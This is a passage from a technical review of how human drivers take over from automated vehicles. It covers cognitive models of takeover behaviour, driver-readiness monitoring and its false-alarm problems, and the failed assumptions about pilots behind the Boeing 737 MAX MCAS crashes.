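The figure is high partly because the notice varied so much. People given 60 seconds took far longer to take over than people given 16, and any model that tracks the notice will explain most of that variation. For example, if drivers took over an average of 15 seconds before the exit regardless of notice, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, a rule that subtracts 15 from the notice would explain about 94% of the variance without modelling any psychology. Tan and Zhang report no comparison with such a rule.

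The model also takes as input part of the takeover time it is meant to predict. In eight of the 40 takeovers, drivers switched between the game and the road before taking over. The length of this period, which the researchers measured with an eye tracker, is one of the three parts of the takeover time. Other inputs, such as how often the driver looked at the road just before taking over, are also available only once the takeover is nearly complete. A car with an eye tracker could update the prediction as the driver looks up, but a designer could not use the model in advance without assuming where the driver will look.

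Designers also need the model to work for drivers it was not fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to seven people and used it to predict the other three, it explained 76% of the variance, with a typical error of 8.10 seconds. For one of the three, it explained only 40%. The fitted value of *ε* was 0.41 in this test and 0.72 in the other, so the data do not give a precise estimate of how long people deliberately wait. An error of 8 seconds matters most when drivers get 16 seconds' notice, because it is half the time available.

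### Active inference

Active inference comes from computational neuroscience. It assumes that people have an internal model of the world, made up of beliefs about the present situation, how it will change and what they would see in each case, together with preferences about what they want to observe. The simulated driver compares possible plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy:

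expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

A plan's pragmatic value is higher when the driver expects it to lead to what they prefer to observe, such as steady progress and no collision. Its epistemic value is how much uncertainty it would remove.

A driver who is reading hears the car make an odd noise and believes there is a 20% chance that it needs help. A glance at the road would settle the question, removing uncertainty of −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.50. If interrupting the reading loses 0.3 in pragmatic value, the driver looks up. A driver who puts the chance at 1% would gain only 0.06 and keep reading. The numbers are invented and leave out the harm from a crash. The approach is appealing because it uses the same calculation for looking and for braking, whereas drift-diffusion models have no such account of why a driver looks up.

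*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) built a model of this kind from takeovers in a driving simulator and found that it captured takeover times accurately. The study then looked for links between the model's parameters and what drivers reported about themselves, using a regression that shrinks weak links towards zero so only substantial ones remain. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

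| Drivers who reported more… | had parameters that implied… | In a takeover, this could mean… |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More uncertainty about whether to take over, because observations said less about the situation | Needing to look for longer before acting |
| Situation awareness | More precise beliefs about the surroundings and how they change | Recognising a blocked lane sooner |
| Trust | A wider range of conditions associated with the same situation | Treating a shrinking gap as normal |

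If these links hold up, a designer could simulate a tired or overtrusting driver by changing a parameter, without keeping volunteers awake all night. So far, though, the links are only correlations with drivers' own ratings, and they do not show how much a parameter would change if the same driver became more tired. As with drift-diffusion models, different sets of parameter values may also produce the same takeover times.

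Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, give a fuller account of how such a model can run. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and the driverless-car company Waymo, simulated people who were already driving, so the model has no alert and no secondary task. At each time step, the simulated driver:

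1. observes the other vehicle's visual angle and expansion rate, and cannot detect looming below a threshold;
2. updates a set of samples that represent what the other vehicle might be doing;
3. projects these samples into the future, favouring those in which the other vehicle obeys traffic rules;
4. adds up surprise, which is how badly the current plan is expected to turn out;
5. extends the current plan if the surprise is below a threshold, and otherwise generates new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy;
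6. carries out the first action of the plan, with a 0.2-second delay for moving the foot between pedals.

The output is a complete course of braking and steering, which the simulated driver can revise several times before the danger has passed. The earlier ACT-R model could not revise its decisions.

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking vehicle ahead and an oncoming car that swerves across the road. They then kept the same values for a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's lane without giving way. The turning car started from a standstill in one version of this test and never stopped in the other. The 26 people in each version mostly avoided the car that started from a standstill and often hit the one that never stopped. The model reproduced this main result, and its median response times were generally within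 0.2 seconds of theirs, but its response times varied less. About a tenth of the people facing the car that never stopped hit it without reacting, which the model cannot reproduce because its driver is never distracted.

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver responded far too quickly. Removing epistemic value, which makes the simulated driver seek information and gives active inference much of its appeal, made almost no difference in these emergencies. The researchers concede that the model could be reduced to something close to a standard engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They found that epistemic value had larger effects where something blocked the driver's view. It might also matter more in takeovers, because a driver who has been reading has a lot to find out, but these tests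 provide no evidence of that.

### A driver with limits

A person with bounded rationality chooses as well as they can, given limited perception, time and attention. Sun and colleagues turn this idea into a simulated driver with four adjustable limits. Two of them set the error in judging the distance *r* to another vehicle, which is random with a standard deviation of

*σ*(*r*) = min(√(*σ*₀² + (*kr*)²), *σ*max)

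where *σ*₀ is the error at close range, *σ*max is the largest possible error, and *k* is chosen so that the error reaches this maximum at 150 m. With *σ*₀ at 0.5 m and *σ*max at 4 m, the standard deviation is 0.7 m at a distance of 20 m and 1.7 m at 60 m. The simulated driver combines successive noisy estimates, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

The third limit, *c*, is the driver's aversion to looming. At each step, the simulated driver incurs a penalty when closing in on the vehicle ahead:

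looming penalty = −*c* tanh(1/*τ*)

Here *τ* is the estimated time to contact. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty cannot grow without limit. With *c* = 5, the penalty is about 1 when contact is 5 seconds away and 3.8 when it is 1 second away. There is no penalty when the gap is steady or growing.

The fourth limit, *d*, is a delay between choosing an action and carrying it out:

action carried out at time *t* = action chosen at time *t* − *d*Δ*t*

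Each step Δ*t* lasts 0.1 seconds and *d* can be up to 20, so the delay can reach 2 seconds.

The simulated driver learns to steer, brake and accelerate through reinforcement learning, trying actions and keeping those that earn more reward. It earns points for progress, lane keeping and reaching its destination, and loses points for speeding, crashing or leaving the road. Sun and colleagues trained it for 50 million steps without limits and another 50 million with limits that changed at random. They used no recordings of human takeovers. The resulting network takes the four values as inputs, so it can drive like a person who sees well but moves their feet slowly, or the reverse.

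Human data come in only when the model has to predict a particular driver. A method called a particle filter keeps 20 candidate sets of the four values and updates them every 0.1 seconds:

1. It changes each candidate slightly at random, since the driver's state may have changed.
2. It simulates the last half-second of driving with each candidate.
3. It gives more weight to candidates whose simulated path is close to the car's real path.
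4. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

The third step follows the rule

new log weight = old log weight + average log likelihood over the half-second

after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The weighted average of the candidates becomes the current estimate of the driver's limits. The model then simulates the next 3 seconds with these limits and issues a warning if the simulation ends in a collision.

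A half-second window is short for estimating the delay. If the true delay is longer, no action the simulated driver chooses during the window takes effect before the window ends, so the filter has little basis for distinguishing a 1-second delay from a 2-second one.

### Testing the warnings

To test the model, Sun and colleagues put 41 people aged 20 to 35 in the cockpit of a production car, surrounded by a curved screen. The car drove itself at 100 km/h along a motorway until roadworks blocked its lane, and the driver had to slow down and move to the right. Alerts came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead, in eight forms. Before the alert, drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. Each person took over 32 times, giving 1,312 takeovers in total.

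The model's simulation starts at the moment the driver pressed the brake, which switched the automation off. It therefore covers the manoeuvre but not the time the driver took to respond to the alert.

The researchers tested the warnings on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they report as 57.3% of all collisions. That implies about 349 collisions, or more than a quarter of all takeovers, so the task was hard. They compared the model with a simulated driver that had no cognitive limits and with a calculation that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction.

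| Method | Collisions flagged at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits updated during the takeover | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| No limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

At 100 km/h, two seconds is 56 m of road, enough for a car to brake or prevent a dangerous lane change. In one collision, the driver moved right into the path of a car approaching from behind. The model issued a warning 2.6 seconds before the impact, 0.8 seconds earlier than the version without limits. The model's estimates of close-range error and delay had begun to rise by then.

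A fair test has to include takeovers that don't end in a collision. Every takeover in this test ended in one, so the results could not contain false alarms, and a system that always issued a warning would have scored 100%. If the model also gave a false warning in 30% of the roughly 963 takeovers without a collision, it would produce about 290 false warnings alongside 312 correct ones, and drivers might soon ignore it.

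The comparison also changes two things at once, because the full model both has limits and updates them. The gain could therefore come mostly from simulating an imperfect driver instead of a perfect one. Testing a version with limits fixed at typical human values would show whether the updating helps.

Sun and colleagues used eye tracking to check whether the estimated limits reflect something real in the driver. They marked peaks, when a parameter was in its top 10% for that session, and periods when the driver's eyes behaved unusually. Unusual behaviour meant scattered or very narrow scanning or unstable fixations for judgement errors, and fast eye movements or rapid changes in pupil size for looming aversion. On average, more than 75% of the peaks in the two error parameters overlapped with unusual eye behaviour, as did about 66% of the peaks in looming aversion. About half of the unusual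 periods for judgement errors, and 40% of those for looming aversion, had no matching peak.

High overlap could arise by chance, because any overlap counted as a match and unusual eye behaviour was common by definition. The cut-offs for scanning alone label 35% of the time as unusual on each measure. If unusual periods lasted 1 second, with 1.5-second gaps between them, a 1-second peak placed at random would overlap with one of them 80% of the time. The researchers do not report the rate expected by chance, so the eye tracking gives only weak support for interpreting the parameters as states of mind.

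### Compared with black-box prediction

A black-box model learns to link measurements to outcomes without representing what happens in between. Some of these models do well on familiar data. Sun and colleagues report that DeepTake, a neural network, classified drivers' takeover behaviour with 83 to 96% accuracy. They also cite a less successful attempt to classify takeovers as good or bad from a 3-second window, which scored 64% on a measure that balances misses against false alarms.

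The simulations described above cannot be ranked by accuracy, because each research team predicted something different.

| Model | Goes in | Comes out | Fitted to people | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Alert, road scene, secondary task | Reaction time | No parameters; rules written by hand | Takeovers during visual or auditory tasks; manual emergencies |
| Tan and Zhang | Notice, trust, eye tracking | Takeover time | Two free values, plus a regression for the threshold | 10 people, 40 planned exits |
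| Wei, McDonald and colleagues | Simulator recordings of takeovers | Takeover time, beliefs | Beliefs about the situation | Simulated takeovers |
| Schumann and colleagues | Positions and speeds of vehicles | Braking and steering | Parameters set by hand on two situations | A third situation, without changes |
| Sun and colleagues | Half a second of driving, traffic | Path for the next 3 seconds | Four limits, updated every 0.1 s | 200 collisions |

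The table also shows that neither Deng and colleagues' model nor Sun and colleagues' covers the whole takeover. Deng and colleagues' model ends with the driver's reaction, which is roughly where Sun and colleagues' begins. A designer choosing between two alerts could use Deng and colleagues' model but not Sun and colleagues', which receives no information about the alert. A designer of a system that helps drivers after they have taken over would need Sun and colleagues' model instead. Joining the two would be harder than running one after the other, because the driver's state when they first press the brake depends on what they saw and did before then.

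Interpretability is the main reason to prefer these simulations to a black box. Sun and colleagues propose matching the assistance to the cause of a simulated crash. If the driver acted too slowly, an engineer can try having the car prepare the brakes, whereas a simpler display might help more if the driver misjudged distance. But a parameter may not represent what its name suggests. If the data are insufficient to estimate a "delay" reliably, advice based on it will be more persuasive than advice based on a black box but may be no better.

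According to Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*, plots of what an active inference model has learned could help researchers follow its decisions and correct errors caused by limited training data. Such errors are much harder to correct in a neural network whose internal values have no individual meaning.

Takeover recordings are expensive, so models that need few of them have an advantage. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to predict reaction times from eye movements in the 5 seconds before takeover (*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*). They recorded 168 trials but could use only 108, from 27 of their 42 participants. A car that relied on an eye tracker might lose data in the same way and have no prediction for some drivers when it needed one. Tan and Zhang's model has the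 same weakness.

Sun and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training in simulation. Their 100 million steps amount to nearly four months of continuous driving, more than any laboratory could record from people taking over. However, the simulated driver learns to pursue whatever the researchers chose to reward. They tested only 200 collisions because repeatedly simulating the future took so much computing, and a car would have to repeat these calculations ten times a second.

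Wei, Garcia, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, estimate a driver's beliefs and preferences from examples of human drivers following another car. This avoids choosing the preferences by hand, but again ties the model to the situations in the examples.

Performance in unfamiliar situations matters most for safety, and Schumann and colleagues' intersection test is the best evidence that a simulated mechanism can carry over to them. They also tested ADAPT, a machine-learned model that predicts road users' paths, on the scenario in which an oncoming car swerves across the road. It matched human behaviour poorly, which they attribute partly to the scarcity of emergencies in its training data. However, they had tuned their own model on that scenario, so the comparison was uneven. A fairer one would train both models on the same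 emergencies and then test both at the intersection.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested their simulated driver only on straight motorways, and everyone in their experiment faced the same kind of roadworks. The simulated driver's limits on distance judgement, looming and delay might well apply on a bend or in fog, but the experiment does not show that they do. A simulation can also fail because it lacks a mechanism. For example, none of this simulated driver's four limits would represent a driver who swerves correctly and then, out of habit, reaches for the button that turns the automation back on.

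## Estimating whether a particular person is ready

A simulation can show what would happen if a driver misjudged distances or was slow to act, but a car that is about to hand over control must estimate the current state of the person in the seat. Readiness is how likely that person is to take over in time and well enough. It depends on the situation as well as the driver. Someone reading a book may be ready for a motorway exit 60 seconds away but not for a stopped lorry 5 seconds away.

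A driver monitoring system estimates readiness from sensor recordings of the driver. Software condenses the recordings into features, such as the share of the last 10 seconds that the driver spent looking at the road. A predictor turns the features into a score, which the car compares with a threshold. If the score is too low, the car can sound an alert or withhold the handover. It can withhold the handover only while the automation can still drive safely or stop, so the estimate is most useful well before the automation reaches its limits.

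| Sensor | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera facing the driver | Gaze direction, blinks, head position | Sunglasses, bright sunlight or the steering wheel can block its view |
| Torque sensor in the steering | Resistance from the driver's hands | Slow to respond, and an object fixed to the wheel can imitate a hand |
| Touch sensor in the wheel rim | Contact with the hands | Contact does not imply attention |
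| Wristband or smartwatch | Heart rate, sweating (through skin conductance) | Movement corrupts the signal, and stress and mental effort can look alike |

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Most monitoring systems on the market check the driver's hands or eyes. Sun and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, call both "weak correlates of a safe takeover". *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which drivers had their eyes on the road but could not avoid a crash after the automation malfunctioned, which they had not expected. The three drivers who hit pedestrians in Lu's experiment also had their eyes on the road, and their hands were on the wheel.

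Drivers can satisfy a hands-on-wheel check without paying attention. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK Department for Transport (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), reports that an occasional nudge of the wheel silences the warnings in most systems that measure torque. Some drivers have pressed the wheel with their lap instead. Even a driver who is holding the wheel may need time to decide how to steer.

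When people are deep in thought or on a hands-free call, they tend to look more at the centre of the road and check their surroundings less. A monitor that scores drivers by how much they look straight ahead could therefore rate a preoccupied driver as more attentive than one who is checking the mirrors. Carsten and colleagues found that systems on the market in 2023 could not detect this kind of distraction in real time.

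If a driver is looking at a phone, that is a good reason to doubt that they are ready to take over, but facing forward is a much weaker reason to believe that they are. In a test-track study that Carsten and colleagues cite, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot responded to takeover demands more slowly after long glances away from the road, and three times a driver failed to respond at all.

### DeepTake

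Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) tried to do better in *DeepTake* by combining many signals. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 for a simple simulator with a 30-inch screen and used data from 17. While the car drove itself, participants talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic. Each person went through 45 events.

For each event, a small neural network received data from the 10 seconds before the takeover demand. The inputs included gaze, pupil size, heart rate variability, skin conductance, the participant's current task, and the car's speed and position. The network also received answers to questionnaires about stress and workload. Separate versions of it predicted three outcomes:

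| Outcome | Possible classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over, or does not | 96% |
| Takeover time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% |
| Takeover quality | Low, medium or high, based on how far the car moved sideways | 83% |

Earlier predictors had reached 61 to 79%, though on different data and with different classes. DeepTake was an encouraging early result, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The roughly 2 million observations that Pakdamanian and colleagues count come from only 765 events and 17 people. They say they split the data randomly into training and test sets, but it is unclear whether the same people appeared in both training and the final test. If they did, the network may partly have learned the habits of individuals.

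The classes also differ from what a car would need to estimate. The alarm was false in six of every 15 events, so a driver who did not take over may have seen that the road was clear. The quality score also favours a swerve of about one lane, so a driver who stopped safely behind the obstacle would have scored "low".

Later classifiers have also scored well in simulators. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines views from three cameras inside the car to classify drivers as ready or not ready. It reached 95.4% accuracy on recordings from the University of Leeds Driving Simulator, but has had little testing outside a simulator.

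### When the hazard matters more than the driver's state

The July 2026 study by Azimi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that body signals alone can show whether a driver is ready to take over. Its 38 drivers took over either for a pedestrian who stepped into the road or for a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before having to take over, they had no extra task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The researchers recorded heart rate variability, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

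The type of hazard had a large effect. After their first control input, drivers with no extra task took an average of 15.1 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. In the pedestrian scenario, the conversation and the memory task each changed the average time by less than half a second, and neither change was statistically significant.

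Azimi and colleagues explain that a driver can quickly settle on a way around a stationary vehicle, but has to keep watching a pedestrian and adjusting to what they do. Part of the difference probably doesn't depend on the driver's state, because even an alert driver needs time to deal with a person walking into the road. Azimi and colleagues suggest that cars should classify the hazard and issue earlier or more urgent alerts for pedestrians.

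The body signals did change with the task, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Drivers had fewer skin responses during the conversation and the memory task than with no task, and they rated the memory task as less demanding than doing nothing. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road. In either case, a monitor that treats a calm body as ready, or an aroused one as overloaded, could get the driver's state backwards.

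These results do not show that the driver's state is unimportant. Timing began at the driver's first input, so it left out any delay in responding to the alert. The data are also compatible with the extra tasks adding or removing about 2 seconds. Because the analysis compared averages between conditions, it did not test whether an individual's signals could predict that person's takeover. The researchers analysed gaze in a separate paper.

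### Setting the threshold from crashes

Training a model to predict readiness requires examples of ready and unready drivers, but nobody can observe readiness directly. Some researchers have asked drivers how ready they felt, and others have asked observers to rate videos of them. Gonçalves and colleagues, at the University of Leeds and the monitoring company Seeing Machines, propose avoiding these subjective ratings by inferring readiness from whether drivers respond in time.

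Their method begins with one dangerous scenario, which researchers recreate in a simulator. They record each driver's state at the moment of the demand, when the driver responds and whether they crash. They then fit an evidence accumulation model in which readiness, *r*, is the starting point:

*r* = the sum of each indicator × its weight

The indicators are measurements such as how scattered the driver's gaze is, and the fit determines their weights. The drift is *μ* per second, the noise is *σ* and the threshold is 1. The evidence gained after *T* seconds is normally distributed with mean *μT* and standard deviation *σ*√*T*, and it has a 99% chance of exceeding *μT* − 2.33*σ*√*T*. For the driver to have a 99% chance of responding within the time budget *T*, their starting readiness must be at least

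minimum *r* = 1 − (*μT* − 2.33*σ*√*T*)

The 99% comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, which uses it to define events that drivers can easily control. With invented values of *μ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.12, a driver needs a readiness of 0.58 if the budget is 3 seconds, but only 0.13 if it is 5 seconds. The same person could therefore be ready enough for the 5-second budget but not for the 3-second one. The formula is slightly too strict because it leaves out drivers whose evidence reached 1 but had fallen back below it when time ran out.

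Gonçalves and colleagues tried the model on data from an existing experiment in which 28 drivers each faced two emergencies. Each time, the car in front braked hard, leaving the driver about 3 seconds to respond. In the model, readiness depended on three eye measurements: the scatter of the driver's gaze, the speed of their blinks, and a score that falls as they look away from the road.

In the model's simulations, 88.5% correctly predicted whether the driver would crash. This is a weak result, because crashes were uncommon and a model that always predicted "no crash" would have scored about 85%. For drivers who had crashed, 55% of simulations predicted a safe outcome. A readiness threshold based on this fit would pass many people who were not ready. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same 56 emergencies they had used to fit the model.

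They present the fit as a proof of concept. The method bases the threshold on an outcome that matters and shows how each indicator contributes, but it needs a new experiment and a new fit for every scenario, and it ignores looming. It also relies on the normal distribution to estimate the slowest 1% of responses using data from 28 people. Confirming the 99% figure directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 drivers, none of whom crashed.

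### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if few drivers are unready. Suppose that drivers are unready 5% of the time, and that the monitor is right 90% of the time about both ready and unready drivers. In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Driver unready | Driver ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
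| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that the driver is unready from 5% to 32%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6%. But its overall accuracy of 90% is a poor measure of its usefulness, because a monitor that never sounded an alarm would be 95% accurate.

The general formula, where *p* is the share of drivers who are unready, is

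share of alarms that are correct = *p* × detection rate / (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate)

If drivers were unready only 1% of the time, about 8% of the alarms would be correct. In an experiment where half the drivers were unready, 90% of them would be correct. Experimenters often give people distracting tasks to make unreadiness common, so a monitor's alarms can look far more trustworthy in the laboratory than they would on the road.

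Reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching the last few unready drivers does. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90 to 99% would increase this share only from 32 to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 1% instead would increase it to 83%.

Frequent checks make the problem worse. At one check a minute, a driver who was ready throughout would hear about six false alarms an hour. In practice the errors would be unevenly spread, so a driver whose sunglasses confuse the camera might hear far more, while another driver might hear none.

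### What each kind of error costs

If the monitor mistakes an unready driver for a ready one, that driver may receive control and crash. A false alarm usually does much less harm, but the harm adds up. Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress. Annoyed drivers may also switch the monitor off or learn to ignore it.

Designers can reduce nuisance alarms by delaying the warning. A contact at the monitoring company SmartEye told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found it annoying to be warned after looking away for 2 seconds. Carsten and colleagues concluded that 3 seconds would be preferable. Car manufacturers were pressing for a longer delay, which would increase the risk from distraction.

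The right threshold depends on what the car will do when the driver falls short of it. If acting would prevent the harm, the car should act when the probability that the driver is unready exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary chime, the car should chime whenever that probability is above about 1%. Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. If an unnecessary stop were as bad as a miss, the car should stop only when the probability was above 50%. The 32% in the example would justify a chime but not a stop. A system with several possible responses therefore needs a probability rather than a ready-or-not verdict. *Driver-Net* lists a continuous score among its next steps.

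The probability also has to be right for drivers on the road. DeepTake's training data included artificial examples of rare outcomes to balance the classes. This common technique helps a network recognise such outcomes but distorts its probabilities. If a network is trained on equal numbers of ready and unready drivers, but only 5% of drivers on the road are unready, then a driver it rates as 50% likely to be unready has only a 5% chance of being so. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often drivers are unready in everyday use, which they cannot measure in a simulator.

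Drivers do not always respond to warnings, so a car that relies on alerts also needs a fallback. In a US survey cited by Carsten and colleagues, 44% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise and 38% of Tesla Autopilot users said the system had locked them out at least once after they had not responded to its warnings for a long time.

An earlier and milder response may avoid some of these drawbacks. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues suggest that the car could warn the driver to engage less with their other task if the predicted takeover is too slow or too poor. The car could do this long before it needed to hand over control, when a false alarm would interrupt a film but not cause an unnecessary stop.

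The car could also test the driver directly. Train cabs have a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver shows no activity for a set time. Carsten and colleagues think that frequent prompts of this kind would annoy and distract a driver who is supposed to be watching the road, but could help check whether a fallback user is ready to resume control. A quick response would show that the person was awake and had noticed the signal, but they might still know nothing about the traffic around them.

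## What must be assumed about the human, and how the Boeing 737 MAX assumptions failed

A designer who counts on a person to step in has to make assumptions about them, often without stating them, because a monitor can check whether someone is awake but not whether they would understand a failure they have never seen. The table lists eight of these assumptions, with the kind of evidence that would show each to be false.

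| Assumption about the person | Evidence that would show it false |
|---|---|
| Is present and able to act | Recordings of people asleep, drunk or out of their seat |
| Notices the alert or hazard | Surprise tests in which some people never look at it |
| Diagnoses the problem correctly | People who name the wrong fault when a simulation pauses |
| Picks the right procedure | Crews who start another checklist or do the steps out of order |
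| Acts in time | Response times with a slow tail that exceeds the time budget |
| Faces one problem at a time | A fault that sets off several alerts or adds other urgent tasks |
| Resembles the people tested | Users with less training or experience who respond differently |
| Keeps behaving as in the test | Slower or different responses after months of normal service |

An intervention usually needs all of the first five to hold, so its chance of success is roughly

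*P*(success) = *P*(able) × *P*(notices) × *P*(diagnoses) × *P*(right procedure) × *P*(in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. If each were 98%, the intervention would succeed about 90% of the time. The formula is a little pessimistic, because people sometimes do the right thing without a correct diagnosis. The remaining assumptions determine whether probabilities measured in a test still apply outside it.

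Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people on board, show what can happen when several of these assumptions fail together. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) draws on the preliminary reports from those investigations to compare what Boeing had assumed about pilots with what three crews did.

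### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and either of the aircraft's two sensors showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds later.

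A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The runaway stabiliser procedure would stop this. It required pilots to hold the control column firmly, switch off any automatic flight controls, move two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

### How assumptions about pilots set the hazard class

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these four assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS:

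- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce any heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Crews follow the memorised procedures they have learned in training.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and the assumptions were consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In its flight-test guide, for example, the FAA assumed that pilots would act quickly enough that heavy control forces would not last for a significant time.

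Safety engineers classify a failure by its worst credible effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. If the pilots responded promptly, an unwanted MCAS movement would do little more than increase their workload or make the aircraft temporarily harder to control. Boeing therefore classified it as major.

The class determines how reliable the system must be. Current FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, which reduced the reliability it had to demonstrate for MCAS and made safety depend more on the pilots.

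### A simulator test without the other alerts

Boeing checked its classification with pilots in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier.

Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever had caused it. One such test can stand for many possible faults, but it misses anything else that a particular fault does. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered warnings that Boeing's test did not include: the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

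The test could therefore estimate

*P*(correct response | the stabiliser moves)

but safety depended on

*P*(correct response | the sensor fails)

These are equal only if the additional alerts don't affect the pilots. They easily could, since each alert takes attention and may point to a different checklist. The stick shaker is also a cue to lower the nose, while a crew counteracting MCAS needs to raise it.

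In 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to act at lower speeds as well. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing left the classification unchanged.

### How three crews responded

The same kind of sensor fault occurred on three flights. The first two were consecutive flights of one aircraft.

| Flight | Sensor error | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements with the trim switches, then used the cutout switches; switched the trim back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again | Flew on with manual trim and landed |
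| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in 6 minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing all 189 on board |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then used the cutout switches; the trim was apparently back on shortly before the crash | Crashed, killing all 157 on board |

All three crews noticed that something was wrong and acted on it, but none began the runaway stabiliser procedure when the stabiliser first moved. That movement lasted 9 seconds, and the Ethiopian captain used the trim switches about 3 seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began.

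The way the stabiliser moved may have made the fault harder to recognise. Boeing had concluded that pilots would identify a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. On these flights the stabiliser moved for up to 10 seconds, responded normally to the pilots' switches and then moved again. The crews also had other problems to consider. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser.

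The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, also criticises Boeing for not informing pilots about MCAS. The three flights show that Boeing could not count on an immediate, correct response. They do not show how much of the delay came from the alerts, because training, experience and the design of the system also mattered. They also do not show how often crews would respond correctly, since investigators studied them because two ended in crashes.

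After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. This again relied on pilots to recognise the problem and follow the procedure. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the stabiliser was still set partly nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level, and the right procedure was harder to complete than it would have been at the start.

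### Is ten seconds slow?

Boeing had evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. According to the House Committee's staff, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic".

The same fault could therefore be major or catastrophic, depending on how quickly the pilot responded. Assigning the fault a single hazard class hides this difference unless the analyst also estimates what share of crews will respond slowly. Even a small share can account for most of the risk.

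A ten-second response is not unusually slow. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, cites simulator studies from the early 1980s of alerts that required immediate action. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect the alert, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow 8 to 11 seconds in total.

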